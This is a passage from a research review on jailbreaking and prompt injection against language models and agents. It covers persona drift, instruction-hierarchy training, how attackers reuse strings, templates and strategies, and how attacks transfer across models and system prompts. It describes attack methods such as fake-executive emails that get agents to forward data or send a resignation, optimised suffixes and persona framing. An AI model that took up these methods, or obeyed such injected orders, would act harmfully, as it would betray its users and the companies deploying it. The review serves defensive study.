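Persona-based jailbreaks drew harmful replies 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without them. Pushing activations towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the harm, usually because the model gave a harmless answer instead of a refusal. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler method on two of the models, changing activations only when they fell below a set point on the axis. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four ability tests. Because both methods changed the models' internal state and left the prompts alone, the results are good evidence that moving away from the assistant contributes to persona jailbreaks. It can't be the whole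 explanation, because roughly 40% of the harmful replies remained.

The position also shifts during conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to the assistant when discussing code or editing text, and moved away from it in emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the newest message, although the conversation shapes that message.

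In another experiment, models were asked to play a role and answer an unrelated question, then given a harmful request. Position in the first reply correlated moderately with harm in the second (*r* = 0.39–0.52), which accounts for 15–27% of the variation. The role instruction was still in the context for the second reply, so the correlation could come from the model processing that instruction again rather than from an internal state carrying over between turns.

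Newer models have since surpassed these open models. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured behaviour instead of activations in 23 frontier models and found that some drifted from their assistant persona even in long coding sessions. The drift occurred unevenly rather than building up slowly.

### Which explanation fits which attack

| Attack | Best-fitting explanation |
|---|---|
| Claimed research or teaching purpose | Competing objectives |
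| Persona or fictional setting | Competing objectives and gaps in safety training, with movement away from the assistant persona |
| Request in verse or code | Mismatched generalisation |
| Plain order in an email or web page | Poor separation of instructions and data |
| Text that imitates the user or the model's reasoning | Role confusion |

The first explanation mostly accounts for framing and persona attacks. A persona attack tells the model to stay in character, an ordinary instruction that conflicts with refusing. Developers may also have trained refusals mainly in the assistant's own voice. That would fit the finding that models refuse less as they move away from that voice, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

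For indirect injection, the second and third explanations are closely related. Poor separation explains why an order in a document can work at all, and role confusion explains why some wordings of it work much better than others. If an email falsely claims to be from the finance director, the model might mistake the text for its user's, or it might correctly attribute the email to someone else and still comply because of the sender's claimed position. Measuring the email's "user" score would help to distinguish these two cases.

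All three explanations treat resistance as learned from examples, so they predict that training against known attacks will help most against similar attacks. They differ on whether better training could eventually be enough. David C doubts that anything can fully remove the risk, whereas Edelman and colleagues have shown that the input already contains a reliable signal of the source, so a model might learn to depend on it.

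### Training models to rank their sources

The most direct remedy is to train models on the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI did this with GPT-5 mini. They state the rule as a procedure that starts with every possible reply and works down from the system message to the developer, the user and tool output:

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

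where *C* is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from source *i*, and *B* is the set still allowed after considering it. If a developer requires English and a user asks for French, no reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's instruction.

Read literally, this rule applies only when instructions conflict. It doesn't stop an order to forward the sales figures, because an assistant can summarise an email and forward the figures too. The rule has to be combined with a second one, that text in a tool's output has no authority by default, and the model has to recognise which text came from a tool.

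Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on messages that another model wrote to make it break a higher-ranked rule, and a simple program checked whether GPT-5 mini had broken the rule. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness on an internal set of fixed prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also paid people to attack the model and adapt their attacks as they went.

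| System | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| With an added output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

This is a large improvement, and the attackers failed more often despite trying harder. However, people liked the model's style slightly less, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%. Guo and colleagues had to include examples that penalised needless refusals, because without them the model refused many more legitimate requests.

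Despite its perfect score on fixed injections, the improved GPT-5 mini was still vulnerable. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. Role confusion suggests one reason why ranking sources can't be enough, since a ranking doesn't help a model that mistakes a web page's text for its user's. Edelman and colleagues propose checking for such mistakes with probes, which flag a tool's output when the model's activations indicate that it is treating part of that output as the user's text. The check requires access to the model's internals, so usually only the developer can run it.

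OpenAI doesn't present training as a permanent fix either. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop in which the company trains a model to find new attacks on its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them. In one attack the model found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. The company expects this work to make attacks harder and more expensive, but calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams.

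David C is more pessimistic about the model itself. He says hierarchy training, detection and the marking of data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They can still make attacks less likely, but he wants developers to put more of their effort into fixed limits on what the system can do. He favours a rule that emerged from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't forward the sales figures, however convincing the email was.

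## Strings, templates and strategies: what is reused

Suppose an attacker's email has got an assistant to forward the sales figures, and the attacker wants to reuse the trick. They could resend the email unchanged. They could keep most of it but change the order to deleting a calendar. Or they could keep only the plan, such as posing as a finance director in a hurry, and write a new email.

An attacker can reuse an exact string, a template with a slot for the request, or a strategy that can be completely reworded, and each level of reuse has its own test. A filter that recognises one email from a fake finance director is easier to build than one that recognises every way of posing as a finance director.

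| What the attacker keeps | Test | If the attack still works | If it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Copy it unchanged into a new conversation | The first success wasn't a fluke | The success was luck, or the system has changed |
| Template | Swap the request | The surrounding text helps with other requests too | The attack depended on that request |
| Strategy | Paraphrase everything except the request | The plan works without the original words | The words mattered, or the paraphrase lost part of the plan |

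To be more exact, let *p*(*T*, *r*) be the chance that template *T* succeeds when it carries request *r*. The tests then estimate three different quantities:

$$p_{\text{string}}=p(T,r),\qquad p_{\text{template}}=\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[p(T,r)\big],\qquad p_{\text{strategy}}=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim S}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[p(T,r)\big]$$

where *S* is the set of templates that carry out one strategy. An attack can do well on the first quantity and badly on the third if one wording happens to work and most others don't. The strategy may still be dangerous, because an attacker who keeps trying new wordings needs only one success.

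For comparison, a tester also needs to try the plain request without the attack, since some requests succeed anyway. The tester also needs to try a harmless request inside the attack text. If the system refuses the harmless request too, it is probably reacting to the surrounding text rather than to the request.

The paraphrase test is the hardest to run properly. Changing one word in twenty shows whether a defence only recognises an exact string, but testing the strategy takes a rewrite that shares almost no wording with the original. Such a rewrite can also remove what makes the attack work. The imitated reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested lost most of its effect when they rewrote it as ordinary prose, because the effect depended on its style. A meaningless string that a program has optimised against a model cannot be paraphrased.

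### What people copy, change and abandon

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped the prompts by edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, and found 131 families. This method picks out prompts that people copied and altered, but it would separate two prompts that express the same strategy in different words.

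About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these smaller families over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for each of the 11 larger families. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and vary prompts that prove effective and let the rest disappear. Their tests give this only weak support, because a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families succeeded 64.4% of the time on GPT-3.5, against 68.5% for prompts from the larger ones.

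Few people put sustained effort into jailbreak prompts. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 shared only one. But 28 accounts worked on them for more than 100 days, and the busiest refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving quickly to newer models as they came out. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection. They evidently thought a known string would stop working.

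Shen and colleagues also ran something close to a swap test. They took five prompts from each of the 11 larger families, put 390 different questions into each prompt, and repeated each combination five times. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions when asked directly and 68.5% with a jailbreak prompt. The first rate is high because the model didn't treat many of the questions as forbidden. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where success rose from 5.3% to 51.7%. The same surrounding text therefore worked with many requests, which makes these prompts templates rather than one-off strings.

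The templates sometimes reduced compliance. GPT-3.5 nearly always helped with political lobbying without a jailbreak prompt, and adding jailbreak prompts lowered the success rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. Some prompts gave the model such a narrow role that it declined unrelated questions.

The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 gave similar results, but on the November version the average success rate of these jailbreak prompts fell to 10.3%, below the 41.6% for plain questions without a jailbreak. The November version also refused to add one and one when the request appeared inside a known jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, and the refusal of a harmless sum suggests that the safeguard responded to the jailbreak prompts themselves.

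Rewording the prompts partly got past the safeguard. Changing 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the safeguard must have relied heavily on wording. More thorough paraphrases raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 36% and 38%, which closed most of the gap with plain questions but still left the average jailbreak less effective than asking directly. These results are better evidence of how OpenAI had patched the model than of how well the strategies survived.

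All of these are jailbreaks aimed at models from 2023. For injections, the best records of reuse come from competitions, and they show both copying and altering. In the SaTML capture-the-flag contest, Damianakis and Psounis found only 47,682 distinct strings among 131,637 submissions, so nearly two-thirds of the entries repeated an earlier one. Contestants may have retried the same string because a model's replies vary. In LLMail-Inject, the email competition, the first 66,723 submissions of the opening phase yielded 58,866 distinct templates, many of them near-duplicates. Contestants there seem to have kept most of a text and adjusted it.

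Duplicates in research datasets are weak evidence of how attackers behave. Almost half of the records that Damianakis and Psounis collected were exact copies of others, but about three-quarters of those copies came from one dataset, TaskTracker, whose 321,888 rows contained only 4,190 distinct instructions.

### Ordinary users and the limits of complexity

Prompts from sharing sites may not be representative of those written by people who don't use such sites. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) drew on 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, some from general chatbots and some from communities that try to break models. They analysed a sample of about 104,000 conversations using 12 measures, such as length, vocabulary, readability and how far a program could compress the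 text.

To compare jailbreak attempts with normal conversations, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta=\Pr(X>Y)-\Pr(X<Y)$$

where *X* and *Y* are scores drawn at random from the two groups. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. Across 36 comparisons the average was 0.016. Only three comparisons passed the 0.15 that Creo and colleagues treated as the smallest difference worth noticing. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than normal conversations (δ = 0.20), with less varied vocabulary and more repetition. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, the complexity of users' messages barely changed over time.

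Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreaking has a practical ceiling and that talk of an endless arms race is exaggerated. The claim of a ceiling goes further than their data support. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever a classifier rated the user's text as toxic, so they included people who were only swearing at a chatbot and left out anyone who politely asked for something dangerous. Their measures also describe the surface of the text, and someone could write an entirely new strategy in short, simple sentences.

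The study also did not measure copying. The longer, more repetitive messages could come from some users pasting in shared templates, but long texts repeat themselves anyway. The study does suggest that most everyday attempts don't need unusual skill, which is consistent with there being many casual users and a few dedicated authors.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people of varied expertise created jailbreak prompts, a process that collections of finished conversations can't show. It also tested a prototype that generated such prompts automatically. If a program can do even part of this work, some of what people reuse can be written down as a general method, separate from any particular text.

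### Do attacks with the same strategy look alike?

Damianakis and Psounis argue that injections must rest on a modest number of strategies, because the space of possible texts is too large to search otherwise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. They expect attacks that share a strategy to form dense regions, where an attacker can move by paraphrasing, with wide gaps between the regions.

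To look for such regions, they took the 4,663 benchmark templates they had labelled, each with its request replaced by a placeholder. They instructed an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to represent each template's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic. The encoder placed similar templates near each other, and a clustering program then grouped them without access to the technique labels.

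On a two-dimensional map with ten clusters, two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 98% of the time if they used the same set of techniques, and 39% of the time if they didn't. Templates from different benchmarks showed no such pattern. The table gives the percentage of pairs that shared a cluster, first on the map and then in three finer groupings that used the encoder's full output.

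| Grouping | Same benchmark, same techniques | Same benchmark, other techniques | Other benchmark, same techniques | Other benchmark, other techniques | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, 10 clusters | 97.8 | 39.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Instructed encoder, 33 clusters | 47.8 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Same encoder, no instruction | 19.5 | 11.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| A second encoder, no instruction | 11.0 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

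The 98% figure is high partly because the map is coarse. With 33 clusters it falls to 48%, which is still five times the rate for pairs with different techniques, so the instructed encoder does capture something about how the templates work.

The encoder may be picking up mostly shared wording. Agent Security Bench, which puts hundreds of tool names into the same few wrappers, accounts for about two-thirds of all same-benchmark pairs, as estimated from the benchmarks' sizes. Many of its same-technique pairs must therefore be identical apart from a tool name. The encoder did group these templates by wrapper rather than by tool. Grouping near-copies shows that it can recognise a template, but to recognise a strategy it would have to group attacks that share a plan and hardly any words.

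When two templates from different benchmarks used the same set of techniques, they shared a cluster 0.3% of the time, against 15% for random pairs. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because many random pairs come from the same benchmark and so resemble each other anyway. A fairer comparison is with pairs from different benchmarks that use different techniques, which shared a cluster 1.3% of the time. Using the same set of techniques did not make two templates any more likely to share a cluster.

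There is some better evidence for the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis scored how well the clusters matched the technique labels using adjusted mutual information:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12\big(H(U)+H(V)\big)-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

Here *I* is the information that the clusters *U* and the labels *V* share, *H* is the information in each alone, and 𝔼[*I*] is the information they would share by chance. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The instructed encoder's 33 clusters scored 0.51, while sorting the templates by benchmark scored 0.40. Without Agent Security Bench, the largest set of near-copies, the scores were 0.37 and 0.32. The clusters therefore give some information about techniques that a template's source benchmark does not, but not much once those near-copies are removed.

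The labels may account for part of the weak result. The test treats two technique sets as different if they differ by a single technique, and the labels are much less reliable for exact sets of techniques than for classes. The encoder may also contribute, since it was trained to represent meaning. The failure across benchmarks shows that this kind of text similarity is not yet a reliable way to find strategies, but it doesn't show that strategies don't exist.

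The experiment compares texts without running them on models, so it can't establish whether two templates exploit the same weakness. One way to test that would be to train a model to resist one template and check whether it also resists the other.

### A larger collection that gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to that test. Developers often train an agent to resist the attacks that an automated tool has found, as OpenAI has done with its Atlas browser. *PIPETTE* examines whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a safer agent.

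One study compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when an injection succeeds. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

He and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, against three attacks that were not used in training either copy. One attack used fixed texts that imitate chat formatting, and the other two repeatedly rewrote their injections, for up to about 250 attempts per task. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on the larger collection carried out the attacker's instruction in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on the smaller collection.

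They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, while supervised training has it copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. The last column below covers a new tool they built. Each figure is the number of tasks lost out of 40 under the most successful of the three attacks.

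| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | New tool's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

According to He and colleagues, an attack tool that finds one successful strategy, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, keeps using it because repeating it earns the same reward as finding a new one. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include mechanisms meant to encourage variety, but these act on the wording rather than the strategy. The RL-Hammer paper reported that the tool satisfied such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on another automated testing tool, most earlier injection tools are designed to find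 attacks that succeed, and any variety in technique is incidental.

If this explanation is right, thousands of PISmith's attacks were rewordings of a few strategies, and training on them repeatedly fixed the same few vulnerabilities.

### How far the result can be trusted

The test was small. If the choice of collection made no difference, a gap as wide as 19 against 11 would still appear about one time in ten, according to a standard statistical test that treats the two sets of results as independent. The other three rows differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them goes the other way. The two collections for Llama-3.1-8B were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of a larger collection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the 40 tasks were ones in which simple attacks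 had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The failure rates would therefore probably be lower on a random set of tasks.

A difference in how many ordinary tasks the copies complete might also explain the main gap. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 55% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, against 61% for the copy trained on PISmith's. An agent that does less of what its user asks may also do less of what an attacker asks. The training method mattered more than the choice between these two collections. With PISmith's attacks, Qwen3-4B lost 19 tasks after reinforcement learning and 5 after supervised training, though the supervised copy also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

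He and colleagues did try to measure variety directly. A language model described how each successful attack diverts the agent, and an encoder turned the descriptions into columns of numbers, *X*. They then looked for a short list of recurring strategies, *D*, from which they could rebuild the descriptions:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description, and the second term penalises explanations that draw on many strategies. A language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from outside the collection.

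For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's list stayed flat or gradually fell after the early stages, even as its collection grew. The new tool's list reached about 0.60; this tool earns an extra reward when a successful attack doesn't fit the existing list.

These scores are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The outside attacks all imitate chat formatting, so a collection could be varied in other ways and still score badly. PISmith's falling score is also odd, since adding attacks to a collection can't remove the strategies already in it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowded out the rarer ones when the program built the list, in which case the score partly reflects the method. They also say they haven't checked the grading model against human judgements.

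The new tool's results are the best evidence in the study. It produced the largest collection of attacks for both models, including 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on that collection gave the lowest losses in all four rows. A larger collection is therefore not harmful in itself. But this collection differed from the others in size, sampling and variety. A cleaner test of variety would train several copies of a model on the same number of attacks, some drawn from two strategies and others from twenty.

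### If attacks are mainly strings

Most people who use a jailbreak didn't write it, and sharing sites spread the same texts with small changes. On this view, defenders face a finite and mostly public list of prompts, and blocking it would stop most casual attempts. OpenAI apparently did this in November 2023, when prompts that had worked two-thirds of the time began to do worse than using no jailbreak at all.

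A filter would then need to recognise known texts and close variants, whatever request they carried. It would also need regular updates, though there would usually be time to make them. In the collection that Shen and colleagues studied, prompts reached the websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. The filter would have to cover unpopular texts too, since they worked nearly as well as popular ones. It would rarely block ordinary messages, but it might block a teacher's email that quotes a well-known jailbreak to explain it.

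A training set would need many known templates, each filled with a range of requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse one request in a template and obey another. It should also include harmless requests in those templates. If a model refuses to add one and one because the request appears in a known template, it has learned to avoid the template's text without learning what is wrong with it.

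### If attacks are mainly strategies

The case for strategies depends on attackers who put in some effort. Zeng and colleagues' persuasive requests often succeeded on GPT-3.5 even though the wording was new each time, so defenders had no shared string to block. Automated tools can now produce thousands of rewordings. If He and colleagues are right, an agent trained on one tool's rewordings can still be vulnerable to a strategy the tool never tried.

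A filter would have to recognise what a text is meant to do, even when the wording is new. This is difficult partly because honest text does the same things. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts asking ChatGPT to play a character. A filter broad enough to catch every version of a strategy would also catch many of these ordinary prompts.

A training set would benefit much more from covering many strategies, each in several quite different wordings, than from containing many attacks. *AutoPI* describes two jailbreak tools, Rainbow Teaming and Ferret, that already search for this kind of variety by looking for an attack to fill every cell of a grid of risk categories and attack styles. Damianakis and Psounis propose using their own classes as a similar checklist for injections, though they haven't yet published a comparison with an unguided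 search.

Developers would also have to test defences differently. Suppose a developer splits PISmith's 7,132 attacks at random, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. If the collection consists largely of rewordings, nearly every test attack will closely resemble one in the training set, and the agent will get an excellent score that doesn't measure how well it handles new strategies. Setting aside whole strategies for the test would give a lower but more accurate score.

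The evidence supports each view for a different kind of attacker. Casual users mostly reuse templates, and a regularly updated list can block many of these with little effort. The list is much less effective against someone who watches a defence and adapts to it, because they can easily change the wording. A training set built around strategies should hold up better, but it still depends on someone having already thought of the strategy.

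He and colleagues' full method partly avoids that dependence by also training the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. The agent can do this without recognising the attack. Agents trained this way carried out the attacker's instruction in zero to four of the same 40 tasks, depending on the model and on which of the two adaptive attacks they faced.

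## Transfer to other requests, models and settings

An attacker whose email has worked on one company's assistant may reuse its template with a different request, try the email on an assistant that runs on another developer's model, or send it to a second company that uses the same model with a different system prompt, tools and safeguards. The attack could transfer in any one of these ways and fail in the other two.

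Let *p*(*a*, *r*, *m*, *s*) be the chance that attack text *a* succeeds with request *r* on model *m* in setting *s*. The setting is everything about the application except the model and the attacker's text. A tester measures one kind of transfer by changing only one of *r*, *m* or *s*.

| Transfer to | What the tester changes | What "universal" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A new request | *r* | One text works with many requests |
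| A new model | *m* | One text works on many models |
| A new setting | *s* | One text works in many applications of the same model |

Researchers use "universal" loosely. In the best-known paper on optimised suffixes, it means a string that worked with many requests, whereas in the 2025 paper on adversarial poetry, it means a technique that worked on models from many companies, although each handwritten poem carried only one request.

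A transfer rate means little without also knowing how often the plain request succeeds in the new setting and how often the same attack succeeds when repeated in its original setting. The repeat is needed because a model's replies vary. Suppose a tester tries 100 texts that each have a 30% chance of success on one model, and keeps the 30 or so that work. If the tester reran those texts on the same model, only about 30% would work again. A 30% success rate on a second model would therefore show no loss in transfer, even though it looks like a large drop from 100%.

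### Optimised suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Zou, Wang and colleagues in July 2023, describes a program that finds strings of mostly meaningless text that make a model more likely to answer a harmful request when added after it. The researchers ran the program on small open models such as Vicuna, then tried the strings on commercial chatbots. With the strings added, GPT-3.5 answered most of the harmful requests, but Claude 2 answered only about 2%.

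So the paper's results already showed that transfer depended on the target. Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, which would make the two models unusually alike. For their highest GPT-3.5 figure, they counted a request as a success if any of several strings worked, so the figure overstates what one string could do.

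*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested the transfer of adversarial strings among 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent. Models trained on people's preferences between better and worse replies were very hard to break, even with strings made for them. Models trained only on example conversations were much more vulnerable. Most strings made for those models also worked with new kinds of harmful request, though they could still fail on other models.

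The way researchers counted successes may also have affected reports of transfer. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the suffix attack among those evaluated by searching replies for refusal phrases. This method counts any reply without such a phrase as a success, even if it is off-topic or useless. Huang and colleagues collected 330 replies to jailbreaks that contained no stock refusal, all of which a phrase search would have passed. People then marked a reply as a success only if it showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely. If one model tends to refuse in stock phrases and another tends to ramble, a phrase search can make an attack seem to transfer when it has only changed how the second model fails to answer.

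Researchers still cite the 2023 paper as showing that suffixes can transfer, and say that later versions of the attack transfer better. This is consistent with the doubts, since transfer between some pairs of models is well established. But the evidence doesn't support the broader idea that a string made for any aligned model will probably work on the rest.

### The same model with a different system prompt

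Most jailbreak tests use a model in its default state, but a company that builds a product usually gives the model a role and a manner. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters by preparing each attack against a model in its default state, then sending the same text to the same model under five other system prompts.

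Each of the five prompts gave the model a personality based on one of psychology's "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. None of the prompts mentioned safety. In this setup the developer sets the persona, so it isn't part of the attack. Park and colleagues tested three published jailbreaks with 50 harmful requests on seven open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, each with at most 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the replies. Without a jailbreak, every model refused every request under every prompt.

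The table gives the results for one of the three attacks, called LAA.

| Model | Success, default state | Lowest with a persona | Highest with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

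On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious persona raised the number of successful attacks from 1 to 29 out of 50 requests, far more than chance would explain. All five personas raised the success rate on that model but lowered it on both Llama-3 models. On Llama-3.1-8B, one persona cut the rate by 52 percentage points, and under a different attack, AutoDAN, a persona cut it by the same amount, from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona raised the success rate above the model's default.

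No persona was safe or dangerous in general. The conscientious persona that added 56 percentage points on Llama-2-7B under LAA added 4 under another attack and none under the third. Developers therefore can't use these results to choose a safe persona.

The exact wording of the persona also mattered. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each persona and tested them on Llama-2-13B, where the default success rate was 14%. The five traits kept the same order, which suggests that the meaning of a persona has a consistent effect when the model and attack stay the same. But the paraphrases averaged 6 to 17 percentage points higher than the originals. The original agreeable persona lowered the success rate to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to 18% on average, so testing one wording per persona is evidently not enough to tell whether the persona raises or lowers the success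 rate.

The researchers also tried 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared online. A philosophy tutor prompt raised the rate by 50 percentage points from the default of 14%, while a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10. The effect therefore isn't limited to personality prompts, and also occurs with prompts much closer to what a real product might use.

They propose reporting how stable a model is along with its average success rate, using

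$$\mathrm{SSI}(m,a)=1-2\,\mathrm{Std}_{s}\big[\mathrm{ASR}(m,a,s)\big]$$

where the standard deviation is taken over the six states and a score of 1 means that the rate never changes. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look almost the same by default, at 88% and 90%, but score 0.88 and 0.62. The measure is easy to misread, though. The best score under LAA, 0.98, goes to Vicuna, which gave way at least 94% of the time whatever its persona.

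These results come from jailbreaks on small, older models, and the most extreme are from a set of over a hundred comparisons, so they can't be used to predict how much a persona would change a leading model today. They are still a good reason for developers to test the finished product, because a model maker's result for the model alone may not apply to it.

### Conversations replayed on other models

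Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, tested transfer between models using whole conversations. They trained an attacking model against each of four small open models, with up to five turns per conversation. They then sent the messages from each successful conversation, unchanged, to the other three models. In a separate test, the attacking model held new conversations with those three.

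| Model that the attacker trained against | Old messages replayed on the other three | New conversations with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.0% | 57.2% |

Much of the attacks' success carried over. The new conversations did better than the replays by 16 to 23 points, which fits the view that an attacker's general strategy transfers better than any fixed wording. The true advantage is probably larger, because the replays used only requests that had already succeeded once, while the new conversations covered all of them.

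The replays are limited evidence about long conversations. In the original tests, 63% to 71% of all requests succeeded in the first turn, so the opening message must have decided the outcome of many replays. When a later message mattered, the attacker had written it in response to a different model's reply, so it may have made little sense in the new conversation.

The four averages also cover different targets. The average for the attacker trained against Gemma includes Mistral, the easiest of the four models to break, but the average for the attacker trained against Mistral does not. Comparing attackers on the same target is fairer. On HarmBench requests, the attacker trained against Llama broke Gemma 82.5% of the time, and the one trained against Mistral did so 50.0% of the time. On Qwen, the same two attackers succeeded 89% and 86% of the time. The gap between them therefore depends on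 the target, which a single transfer rate can't show.

Feng and colleagues attribute the poor transfer from Mistral to the kinds of persuasion that worked on it. Appeals to commitment and to relationships accounted for 7.8% of successful attacks on Mistral and at most 2.5% of those on the other models. That difference looks too small to explain the 27-point gap between the attackers from Mistral and Gemma. A simpler explanation is that weak attacks succeed against Mistral, so success there is poor evidence that an attack will work on other models.

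The rates may be too high because the same classifier judged the replies and supplied the reward in training, so an attacker could have learned to elicit replies that the classifier wrongly marks as harmful. The paper also gives no rate for replaying the conversations on the model they came from, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to the change of model.

### What competitions add

The suffix, persona and replay experiments all tested jailbreaks. For injections into agents, the best-known large test is a 2025 public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Contestants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents across 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. The organisers then ran some of the successful attacks on 19 models and reported that attacks transferred well between models and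 between tasks. A model's size and general ability were only weakly related to how well it resisted.

The organisers chose high-impact attacks for the second test, and about 97% of the original attempts had failed on their first target, so the result doesn't show that a typical injection transfers well. It is still worrying for defenders, because an attacker can also select the most effective attacks.

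A benchmark built from old attacks measures how well those attacks transfer to a new model, even if nobody describes it as a transfer test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition. The result is useful because an outside company made the benchmark, but it has the usual limits of tests that use existing attacks.

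### Current injection rates

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. The table gives recent attack success rates. For some models, OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail, which the table converts to a success rate.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.05% |
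| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |

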